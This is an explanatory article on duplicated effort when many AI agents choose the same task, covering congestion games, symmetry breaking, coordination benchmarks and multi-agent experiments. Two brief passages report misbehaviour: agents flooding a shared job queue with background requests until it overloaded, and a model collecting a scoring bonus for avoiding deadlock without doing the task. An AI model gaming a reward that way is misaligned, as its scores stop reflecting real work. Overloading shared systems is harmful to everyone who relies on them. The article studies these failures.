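# Duplicated effort when many AI helpers chase the same need

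## The problem and a small worked example

Duplicated effort among helpers arises when several agents, each free to choose whom or what to help, choose the same need. The extra helpers add little or get in one another's way, and the needs that none of them chose go unserved. Game theorists have studied the structure of the problem since the 1970s, mostly under the name of congestion. Roboticists meet it when they divide tasks among machines, and moral philosophers when they ask what a person achieves by giving help that others would have given anyway. It has lately become a practical matter in software, where people run many AI agents at once on a single job. (An AI agent in this sense is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by editing files and running tests.)

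A project at the AI company Anthropic, reported by InfoQ (2026) in February, shows the problem unusually clearly. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting sixteen copies of the language model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. At first the work was easy to divide because hundreds of independent tests were failing, and each agent picked a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and all hit the same bug. Each agent fixed it, and they overwrote one another's changes. As a result, the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have, and the kernel's other faults remained unfixed.

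Carlini used no orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a job and assigns the parts. Each agent chose its own task, usually what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. Agents could claim a task by writing a small file with its name, but this did not prevent the jam, presumably because the kernel looked to every agent like one job with one visible fault. A new test ended the jam by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new compiler. Different agents then met failures in different files, which exposed the other bugs that had been there all along.

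A *helper* is an agent that chooses which need or task to work on, and a *need* is a task, problem or beneficiary that there is value in serving. In Carlini's project, each bug was a need. *Salience* is how easily a helper notices a need, regardless of the need's importance. A bug that stops every build is very salient, but it may not be the worst bug in the program. *Coverage* is the share of needs, or of their total value, that at least one helper serves. *Duplicated effort* is work on a need that adds nothing, or less than it would add elsewhere, because other helpers already serve that need. The *global reward*, written G, is a single number that measures how well the whole group of helpers has done.

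### What the group loses

The sixteen agents wasted work, interfered with one another, and left other needs unmet. These losses often occur together, but they differ in size and need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them.

Wasted work is the easiest part of the problem to count. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent that wants to change a project opens a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or reject. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests by AI agents and found that in 142 of them the maintainers pointed to another pull request that already made the same change. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes. Of 326 that maintainers had closed without merging, 72 (22.1%) were closed because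 another pull request had resolved the issue first, which was the most common reason, ahead of failed tests.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence because both teams drew their samples from the same collection of pull requests. Both also sampled only failures. Alam and colleagues report that 26.1% of the agents' bug fixes were closed without merging, so if their sample is typical, roughly 6% of all the fixes failed because they were redundant. The competing pull request did not always come from another agent. It could have come from a person, or from the same agent on a second attempt.

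Interference is worse than waste because the extra helper damages the others' work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents twenty small programming tasks. In one run, three agents claimed the same task in the opening round, a function for formatting numbers, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Agents that chose their own tasks edited the same file at the same time, or replaced a file that a teammate had finished earlier. The median number of failed tests was 19 in these teams, against 4 in teams whose tasks a program had assigned beforehand. The self-organising teams' median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for the preassigned teams. Interference explains only part of that gap, since the self-organising teams also spent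 more rounds exchanging messages.

How much AI helpers interfere with each other depends on the model they run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents, each swarm building a fantasy game over twelve hours. Swarms running two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened hundreds of pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the comparison, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes merged.

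Unserved needs leave the least trace, since nobody opens a pull request for a bug that no agent looked at. The number of unserved needs can also vary independently of the amount of wasted effort. Suppose there are four needs that take one helper each. With eight helpers, at least four are superfluous even if every need is met. If there are only two helpers, at least two needs go unmet, however sensibly the helpers choose. Duplication does avoidable harm when a helper who adds nothing to one need could have contributed to another.

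### Four helpers and four needs

Four helpers face four needs, A, B, C and D, worth 10, 6, 5 and 4. One helper fully serves a need, and a second helper at the same need adds nothing. G is the total value of the needs that have at least one helper. This is a small case of what *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design* (2017) calls a covering problem, in which a designer assigns agents to a finite set of resources to maximize the total value of the resources with at least one agent.

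Suppose that each helper receives the full value of the need it serves, even if other helpers serve it too. A helper then receives 10 for choosing A and at most 6 for any other need, whatever the other three do, so all four choose A. They meet only one of the four needs, and G is 10, or 40% of the total value. One helper per need would have given a G of 25. Even if each helper had picked a need uniformly at random, G would have been higher, averaging about 17.

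However, the helpers' own reports look excellent. Each helper can truthfully say it worked on a need worth 10, and the four reports add up to 40 because they count the same 10 four times.

The helpers in this example need not be greedy. "Pay" can stand for whatever motivates a helper, and one that wants only to do good, but measures good by the importance of the need in front of it, will also go to A. A helper that cared about G itself and could see three others already at A would go to B and raise G to 16, but helpers that choose at the same moment can't see what the others have chosen.

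People who run groups of well-meaning agents seem to know this problem from experience. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records a week in which ten AI agents had the goal of doing as many kind acts as they could. In an opening message, the organiser advised them to go in many directions in parallel and warned against "clustering on the same attempt". According to the site's account, which a language model wrote and which may contain errors, the agents divided up their approaches within minutes. Several still spent the next days doing the same kind of act, sending unsolicited thank-you emails to largely different recipients, until two well-known programmers complained.

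### Stable patterns and good ones

The four-need example is a *congestion game*, in which each player chooses one or more options and the payoff of each option depends on how many players choose it. A road is the standard example, since it gets slower with every driver who takes it. Under the reward rule above, the payoff stays constant, because each helper that chooses A receives 10 whether it is alone or one of four. Other rules let the payoff fall as more helpers choose the same need.

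Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game of this kind has at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice rather than choosing at random, and no player can gain by switching while the others stay put.

To see why, let p<sub>r</sub>(k) be the payoff to each helper serving need r when k of them serve it, and let n<sub>r</sub> be the number serving it now. For each need, add up p<sub>r</sub>(1) + p<sub>r</sub>(2) + … + p<sub>r</sub>(n<sub>r</sub>), then sum over all the needs. Game theorists call this total a *potential*. When a helper leaves need r for need s, the potential loses p<sub>r</sub>(n<sub>r</sub>) and gains p<sub>s</sub>(n<sub>s</sub> + 1), so it changes by the same amount as that helper's payoff. Every move that increases the moving helper's payoff therefore raises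 the potential. There are only finitely many ways to place the helpers, so these moves must eventually stop, and then no helper can gain by switching. The argument requires each need to give the same payoff to every helper serving it. If helpers value the needs differently and also crowd them to different degrees, there may be no stable arrangement.

Start the four helpers from the best arrangement, one at each need, and let them move one at a time under the same pay rule as before:

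| Helpers at A, B, C, D | Gain to the helper who just moved | Potential | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | – | 25 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 31 | 21 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 36 | 16 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 40 | 10 |

Each move benefits the helper who makes it but leaves the group worse off. The helpers eventually stop moving, as the theorem guarantees, but the stable arrangement they reach is the worst row of the table.

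The usual measure of the shortfall is the *price of anarchy*, which is welfare at the worst stable pattern divided by the best welfare attainable. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) also uses the *price of stability*, the same ratio for the best stable pattern. In the four-need example both are 10/25, or 0.4, because the only stable pattern has all four helpers at A. The ratio can be much lower. With a hundred helpers and a hundred needs of nearly equal value, every helper would choose the need worth slightly more than the rest, and G would be about 1% of its best possible value. Because a designer often has to fix the pay rule before knowing the needs, *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) stresses guarantees that hold over a whole family of games.

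A group can also miss good stable patterns. Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, studied a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur had posed about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant with up to sixty visitors and unpleasant with more. If this is treated as a congestion game among a hundred people, the pure stable patterns are those in which exactly sixty go. These patterns waste nothing, but there are an enormous number of them, and each requires some people to go and others to stay home. People who reason alike and cannot confer have no way to work out which of them should stay home. If each person instead goes with the same probability, Bell puts the equilibrium probability at 0.6 for one set of payoffs. Attendance then keeps straying above and below capacity, and everyone would be better off with a probability of about 0.5. She suggests that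 uncertainty about what others will do may be an important source of congestion in large decentralised systems.

Even helpers who all want the best arrangement face the same difficulty with the four needs. There are twenty-four ways to assign one helper to each need, and a helper cannot tell from the values 10, 6, 5 and 4 which need it should take.

A second helper can still be useful. The example assumes that one helper is enough and never fails, but real helpers stall, make mistakes and disappear. Mieczkowski and colleagues point to MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines, which deliberately gives a slow task to several machines and takes the first result to arrive. A group of helpers has to avoid useless duplication while keeping the kind that protects against failures and delays.

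One kind of remedy changes the reward so that a helper who joins three others at A no longer gets credit for the full 10. A *difference reward*, for instance, credits each helper only with what its presence adds to G. The other kind changes how helpers claim tasks so that they stop going to a need that already has a helper. An orchestrator can hand out the work, or helpers can use a public record like the small files in Carlini's project.

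## Why similar AI agents choose the same task

In the four-need example, all four helpers choose A because of the pay rule. AI agents often choose the same task even when no reward leads them to it, because they are so alike. They may run the same model, read the same information and consider the same task the obvious choice. If they also choose at the same time, none of them can see what the others chose before deciding.

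### The same model in the same situation

A language model's next action depends on its training and on its *context*, the text it is working from, such as its instructions, earlier messages and the output of its tools. Copies of one model share the same training. If they also share the same context, they differ only by chance, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. When one continuation is far more probable than the rest, most copies draw the same one.

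In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, agents sometimes made identical choices. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, thirty agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents had no guidance about subject matter, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

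Agents also converged when choosing whole projects. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half decided to build either a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. They converged even though they could communicate, and those with similar projects hit similar failures.

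Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would. That comparison is a prediction, since Anthropic reports no human groups doing the same tasks. The company also picked these cases as examples, so they show that convergence can be extreme but not how common it is.

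The caveat about context fits Carlini's compiler project, where the same sixteen agents spread out once a new test showed them different failures.

### The same idea of what is obvious

Using several different models would remove one cause of convergence, but the models may still agree about which option stands out. Game theorists call such an option a *focal point*, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than twenty models with people on tasks that include Schelling's kind of puzzle, in which players who cannot talk win a prize only if their choices match. A shared sense of which choice is obvious helps those players match, but it makes it harder for AI helpers to spread out across tasks.

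Different models often give similar responses to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 such requests to more than seventy models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of the responses with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

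Those figures make the models look more uniform than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It therefore examines pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Even these had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge somewhat, but much less than the comparison with unrelated responses suggests.

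The share of agents that make the most popular choice is a more useful number for understanding duplicated effort. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this share by asking fifteen models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and having another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 responses (80.5%), but time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

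They also tried rewording the request. The two strongest rewordings told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. These cut the share of the most common idea to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more responses became hard to classify. Giving every copy the same instruction to be original can move them all to the same second choice.

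Neither study had usable human responses for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of humans might also give similar answers.

### Identical agents need a source of difference

Suppose four helpers run the same deterministic program, so the same inputs always produce the same action. They start in the same state and receive the same information. They all take the same first action, which leaves them in identical situations, so they take the same second action too. If one ever chooses task A, all four do. Discussion can't help them, because they all send and receive the same messages. If one proposes "I'll take A and you take B", the other three propose it too.

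Computer scientists use the term *symmetry breaking* for creating a difference between identical agents. Dana Angluin proved the founding result in 1980. She studied whether networks of identical computers without names or numbers could elect a leader, which means agreeing on exactly one computer to play a special role. She proved that in a wide class of symmetric networks they cannot.

Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a short proof for computers arranged in a ring. They all start in the same state, and all the channels between them carry the same messages. If one computer can take a step, each of the others can take the same step, and once they all have, the ring is symmetric again. This can continue forever without any computer standing out, so no program is guaranteed to finish with one leader.

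Dividing up tasks is at least as hard as choosing a leader. If identical helpers could always settle on one need each, the helper that took A could serve as the leader, and they would have done what Angluin proved impossible. Conversely, Fokkink notes that once the network has a leader, every computer can get a name, and named helpers can divide the tasks by a fixed rule, such as the first taking A and the second taking B.

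Angluin's impossibility result no longer applies once the agents differ in some way, such as by a number, a position, an arrival time or a private coin toss. Language models usually draw their words at random, which works like a private coin toss, so the theorem doesn't rule out their dividing tasks. But if the random draw nearly always leads to the same task, the agents will rarely choose different ones.

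*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of copies of the same model in several kinds of game. Their identical reasoning helped in games that rewarded choosing the same action, but in games that rewarded choosing different actions, they were still more likely to choose the same one. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help, because it gave neither a reason to be the one who yields. Some models that the experimenters ran locally were especially bad at choosing different actions, while models hosted by their developers did considerably better.

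### Forecasts that everyone shares

A helper that cannot see the others might try to predict what they will do. In the four-need example, a helper could reason that the other three will go to A because it is the obvious choice, so it should take B. If all four reason this way, they all go to B and G is 6, less than the 10 they would have achieved without thinking about one another. If they all anticipate this too and move to C, G drops to 5.

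Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, made the general point with the example of the El Farol bar, where people go only if they expect fewer than sixty to come. If everyone believes that few will go, everyone goes, and if everyone believes that most will go, nobody does. Either way, acting on the shared belief makes it false, so Arthur concluded that "Expectations will be forced to differ."

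He then simulated the bar, giving each of the hundred people a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance never stopped fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted a crowded bar and 60% an uncrowded one.

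Arthur assigned the rules at random, so the people in his simulation differed from the start. The simulation therefore doesn't show that failure forces people to differ. Arthur left open what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Since they would also share the same attendance record, they would all find the same rule most accurate, and each week either all hundred would go or none would. Their forecasts would keep failing, and they would all switch rules together. Copies of one AI model are closer to this case than to the one Arthur simulated.

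*The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities* (Zambrano, 2004) showed that everyone can share a correct forecast, provided it is about probabilities. Everyone can know that each person goes with a probability of about 0.6, as in Bell's equilibrium, and nobody has a reason to change. Zambrano also ran Arthur's program for 10,000 weeks and found an average attendance of 59 with a standard deviation of 12.8. A hundred people deciding independently at random would produce a standard deviation of only about 5, so although Arthur's forecasters used different rules, their choices were still somewhat correlated.

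Anthropic's agents had a related problem when they managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. An agent that requests a slot more often than the others may get its job in first. With no other way to coordinate, the agents all set up background programs that requested slots thirty times a second, which removed the advantage and overloaded the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

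### Choosing at the same moment

Agents that take turns can avoid much of this, since each can see what the previous one did. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures the difference that taking turns makes, using a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. This standstill is called a *deadlock*. It has the same cause as duplicated effort, which is that identical agents make the same move at the same time, but it is a different problem because the forks are tools, not needs.

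In each game, copies of one model played all the philosophers for up to 30 turns. A game counted as a deadlock if play reached a standstill, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten the target number of meals. The table below gives the share of games that deadlocked, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row shows results for a program that picks legal moves at random.

| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
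|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

The effect of taking turns is far too large to be chance for Gemini and Llama, even with only 30 games in each condition. Claude Opus 4.5 is the exception because it was too cautious, which a schedule cannot fix. When the philosophers acted one at a time, it spent about 36% of its turns waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and most of its games ran out of time.

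When all the philosophers acted at once, none of the five models deadlocked less often than the random program. Random moves help avoid collisions because they differ from one philosopher to the next, but they are less effective at getting everyone fed. The random program produced 0.30 meals per turn, against about 0.45 for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. A model can also avoid deadlock without making any progress. A follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), found that Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without producing a single meal, because the scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock.

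The DPBench experiments also tested several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often. One round of messages before each move barely changed its deadlock rate of 87%, but with three rounds it had no deadlocks in 20 games. In a single round, all the philosophers announce their plans at the same time, so a philosopher who learns of a clash can't propose a new plan before acting. With more rounds, they can build on small differences between their messages to agree on who does what.

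Two changes to the instructions also eliminated deadlock in the 20 games played with each. One told the philosophers to wait a turn or two at unpredictable moments. The other numbered them and had even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. The philosophers ate 0.73 meals per turn with the numbering rule and only 0.28 with random waiting. Differences between agents are of little use without a rule for acting on them. The original instructions had already given each philosopher a different name, but the model still deadlocked in 90% of games.

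Deadlock fell to 5% under a third set of instructions, which told each philosopher to predict its neighbours' moves first and to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork. The suggestion to wait may explain part of the drop, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about shared forecasts.

These results come from models released in 2025, and most of the remedies were tried on only one of them. Even with no deadlocks in twenty games, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%.

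### How far random choice helps

Random choice is the simplest way to get identical agents to choose differently, since it requires no messages, numbering or turn-taking. In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) analysed how well it can work. They assumed that identical players choose among sites of different value without seeing one another's choices, and that all follow the same rule because they cannot agree beforehand on who goes where.

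Let each of k helpers go to need r, which is worth v<sub>r</sub>, with probability p<sub>r</sub>. All k helpers miss the need with probability (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)<sup>k</sup>, so the expected value of G is the sum over all needs of

v<sub>r</sub> × [1 − (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)<sup>k</sup>].

In the four-need example, suppose each helper independently picks one of the four needs uniformly at random. The chance that all four helpers miss a given need is (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 32%. On average, the helpers serve about 68% of the total value, or 17.1 out of 25. All four pick different needs in only 24 of the 256 outcomes, or about 9% of the time.

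They can do slightly better by favouring the valuable needs. A helper at a need adds v<sub>r</sub> to G only if the other three have stayed away, which happens with probability (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)<sup>3</sup>. If the expected addition v<sub>r</sub>(1 − p<sub>r</sub>)<sup>3</sup> were higher at one need than at another, the helpers could raise G by shifting some probability towards the first. At the best rule it must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that 1 − p<sub>r</sub> is proportional to v<sub>r</sub><sup>−1/3</sup>. The four probabilities must also add up to 1, and this fixes them:

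| Need | Value | Probability that a helper chooses it | Probability that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 37.5% | 15% |
| B | 6 | 25.9% | 30% |
| C | 5 | 21.3% | 38% |
| D | 4 | 15.2% | 52% |

The expected value of G is now about 17.7. Knowing the values of the needs adds only 0.6 compared with uniform choice, and D goes unserved more than half the time.

The result is similar in larger groups. Collet and Korman prove that the best shared random rule always achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what perfect assignment would. In the earlier case of a hundred helpers and a hundred nearly equal needs, random choice raises the share served from about 1% to about 63%. No rule that all the helpers follow independently can raise it further.

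These figures assume that the helpers draw independently and with the right probabilities, which a language model trying to choose at random may not do. If each of the four helpers chose A with 80% probability, about as often as the models chose the river, and otherwise chose evenly among B, C and D, the expected G would be only 13.6. It is safer to have an ordinary program make the draw, as Carlini's test did when it selected files.

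The best random rule achieves 17.7 out of a possible 25, so perfect assignment would add 7.3, or 29% of the total value. Communication, claims or an orchestrator can add at most this much here, and they also add overhead. In DPBench, three rounds of discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model.

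## Duplicated work and repeated steps in language-model teams

The logs of a language-model team usually contain a lot of repetition, but only some of it comes from several helpers choosing the same need. Suppose three agents are writing a report on a shortage of computer chips. One may get stuck in a loop and run the same failed search five times. Two may take the same subtask, such as this year's supply chains, while nobody covers last year's. All three may have different subtasks but spend their first half hour *re-exploring*, or working out background that another agent has already worked out, such as the report's purpose and which terms to use. Their finished sections may also overlap, with two explaining the same factory closure.

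These problems need different remedies. Dividing the work better won't stop looping, because an agent can loop even when it works alone. Agents can repeat each other's exploration even when the work is perfectly divided, because different subtasks can require the same background. Overlap between finished sections may be harmless if both need the same fact, and a designer may want some overlap as a check. Of these problems, only the case of two agents working on the same subtask clearly fits the pattern of the four-need example. Published figures often combine several of these problems or measure just one.

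### What "step repetition" counts

One such figure, 15.7%, comes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) and is easily mistaken for the rate at which agents duplicate each other's work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), using traces, the full logs of agents' runs, from seven popular frameworks for running agent teams. Six expert annotators labelled what had gone wrong, and the researchers refined the taxonomy over several rounds of comparing the labels. The final version has fourteen kinds of failure in three groups: faults in system setup, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

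The annotators' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To label more traces, the researchers also built and validated a language-model judge. The April 2025 version of the study covered over 200 tasks, and the October 2025 version covers more than 1,600 traces.

In the October version, *step repetition* makes up 15.7% of the failures. The label applies when an agent redoes a step that it or another agent has already completed, so the percentage doesn't separate looping from one agent repeating another's work. The label may also miss duplicated effort when two agents start the same subtask at the same moment, because neither is redoing a completed step.

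The 15.7% is also a share of failures, not of runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives a full MAST breakdown with the same figure for step repetition, and its fourteen percentages add up to 100%. If every run had one repeated step and five other failures, step repetition would make up only about 17% of the failures. The share can also rise without any increase in repetition if models get better at avoiding the other failures, so it is a poor guide to newer models. The figure is also old, since the runs in the April version used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which date from 2024.

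Jha and colleagues most likely took their percentages from MAST, so the matching figure is probably not independent confirmation. They present the breakdown as a description of their own runs, but each of those runs had only one agent, and the breakdown includes failures such as ignoring another agent's input.

Their other counts come from runs in which a single agent diagnosed a fault in a cloud computing system from saved logs, alerts and measurements. Step repetition was the most common failure for all three models they compared, Gemini 3 Flash (36 instances), GPT-OSS-120B (86) and Kimi K2. Because there was no second agent, all of this repetition was looping. A team could therefore score high on step repetition without any agent duplicating another's work.

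Repetition was also common in runs that succeeded. With Gemini 3 Flash, most successful runs contained repeated steps, at a rate of either 71% or 59%. The other figure is for failed runs, but the paper is ambiguous about which is which, because the sentence names successful runs first while the comparison just before it gives the figure for failed runs first. Another failure, approving an incorrect answer, separated the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

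Jha and colleagues examined repeated tool calls and found that most came from agents rerunning a failed command without correcting it. About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated an earlier call. The researchers suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem, as when a new clue gives an agent reason to fetch the same data again, but they found no evidence of this in the repeated calls. Much of the repetition in successful runs may therefore have been waste that didn't prevent the agents from succeeding.

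Better record-keeping can limit looping. In Jha and colleagues' system, an ordinary program decides which component the model examines next and records each finding. The program sends the model back to a component when a finding about a neighbouring one changes, but by default it allows at most five visits to each component, with at least two other examinations between visits. The system averaged seven times the ordinary agents' score on a measure that rewards finding the right causes in most runs. It also differed from them in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from less repetition.

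### When two agents run the same search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes clear cases of agents doing the same subtask. The system's lead agent splits a user's question into parts for subagents, which search for information at the same time. In Anthropic's evaluation, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4.

At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents sometimes misread these or ran exactly the same searches as each other. In one case, a subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Although the lead agent assigned the work, its instructions were so vague that the subagents still had to choose what to work on, and the current shortage was probably the most obvious reading of the request.

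Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The boundaries matter because the subagents could not coordinate once they had started, and the lead agent could not redirect them because it waited for the whole group to finish. The task description was therefore the only chance to prevent two subagents from doing the same work.

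The lead agent also needed to know how many subagents to use. Early versions sometimes launched fifty for a simple question, far more than it had parts. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 |
| Complex research | More than 10 | No set number |

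Anthropic reports that agents duplicate work when they lack detailed task descriptions, and it explains how vague instructions cause this. But it doesn't report how often agents duplicated work before and after the instructions became more detailed, so its account doesn't show how much duplication the added detail prevented. Current lead agents may also write better instructions without being told to.

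The amount of text a team processes is not a good measure of duplication either. Anthropic found that single agents use about four times as many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Some of this extra text is duplication, but much of it is useful. The team of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. According to Anthropic, such teams do better mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

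### Overlap in what the agents hand in

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured overlap directly in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked a team of agents to write a market-research report for a new coffee shop. An allocator agent divided the job among three workers, and every agent sent exactly one message, so the workers could not discuss who would do what. The allocator had instructions to avoid overlapping assignments and could leave a worker idle.

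The experiment varied how vague the user's request was and whether the workers could see it. Three requests and two arrangements, with three runs of each combination, gave eighteen runs. GPT-5 read the dialogue from each run and scored its redundancy from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as high.

All eighteen runs had some redundancy. Even the clearest request, which strongly hinted at a split into three parts, led to low or medium overlap. Overlap scores were higher when the workers could see the user's request as well as their own assignments. Huang and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but a worker that sees the whole request may try to answer all of it.

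Some of the highest scores came from the moderately vague request, which they judged to need only two workers. The allocator gave work to all three anyway, and when the workers could also see the request, the scores were 6, 7 and 8. This request differed from the clearest one in both vagueness and the number of workers it needed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The explanation based on the number of workers agrees with Anthropic's experience, in which adding agents to a small question was a common mistake.

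The scores also don't measure how much the overlap hurt the team's work. Huang and colleagues define a failure of role allocation as a necessary role going unfilled or the team performing worse than it could have with a better assignment, but in this experiment they scored only redundant or unnecessary work. A run that scored 8 might have omitted an important part of the report, or it might have covered everything and repeated some of it. Measuring coverage would distinguish these cases.

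Some overlap in a report is hard to avoid, since a section on pricing and one on competitors both need the competitors' prices. The experiment had three runs per condition and a single judge, so the broad comparison between the two arrangements is more reliable than any particular score. Several other experiments in the same paper used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the current leading models.

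### Learning the same background twice

Even when an orchestrator divides a job so that no two workers share a subtask, each worker may still have to rediscover information the orchestrator already has, such as the user's aims or the decisions made so far. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this the *re-exploration cost* in *SquidAgent*. A single agent also has to explore a task before starting, but it does so once and keeps the results, so the re-exploration cost includes only the exploration that workers repeat.

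They distinguish this from the *alignment cost*, the effort of making separately produced parts fit together. If six workers each write one chapter of a mathematics textbook, one may number its theorems differently from the others or use another symbol for the empty set. A single author would choose these conventions in the first chapter and follow them in the rest. The team's work plan may leave them out, because it records which chapters depend on each other but not which small decisions they share.

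Parallel work takes as long as its slowest part, plus these two costs. If the parts take t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on, re-exploration takes E and alignment takes A, parallel work is faster only when

t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub> + … > (the longest t) + E + A.

In other words, the time saved by working simultaneously must exceed the time spent re-exploring and aligning.

The SquidAgent system applies this rule before each stage of a job. It measures effort in output tokens, the units of text that a model writes, because models are poor at predicting how long their work will take. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for output length but only 0.16 for time.

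To reduce re-exploration, SquidAgent starts each worker from a copy of the orchestrator's conversation. To reduce alignment, the orchestrator first writes down shared conventions such as notation and file formats. Lin and colleagues treat re-exploration (E) as roughly zero and estimate alignment (A) by the length of the conventions.

### A worked example

Three stages from their experiments show how the rule works. One job was a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices, and another ended with three reports on climate data. Lin and colleagues give the estimated alignment cost of each stage and the ratio between working one part at a time and working in parallel. If the parts within a stage are equally long, those two figures determine the rest of the table, rounded here:

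| Stage | Parts | Tokens per part | One at a time | Alignment cost | In parallel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 6 | 14,000 | 84,000 | 2,500 | 16,500 | 5.09 |
| Appendices | 4 | 3,400 | 13,600 | 6,000 | 9,400 | 1.45 |
| Climate reports | 3 | 2,250 | 6,750 | 5,000 | 7,250 | 0.93 |

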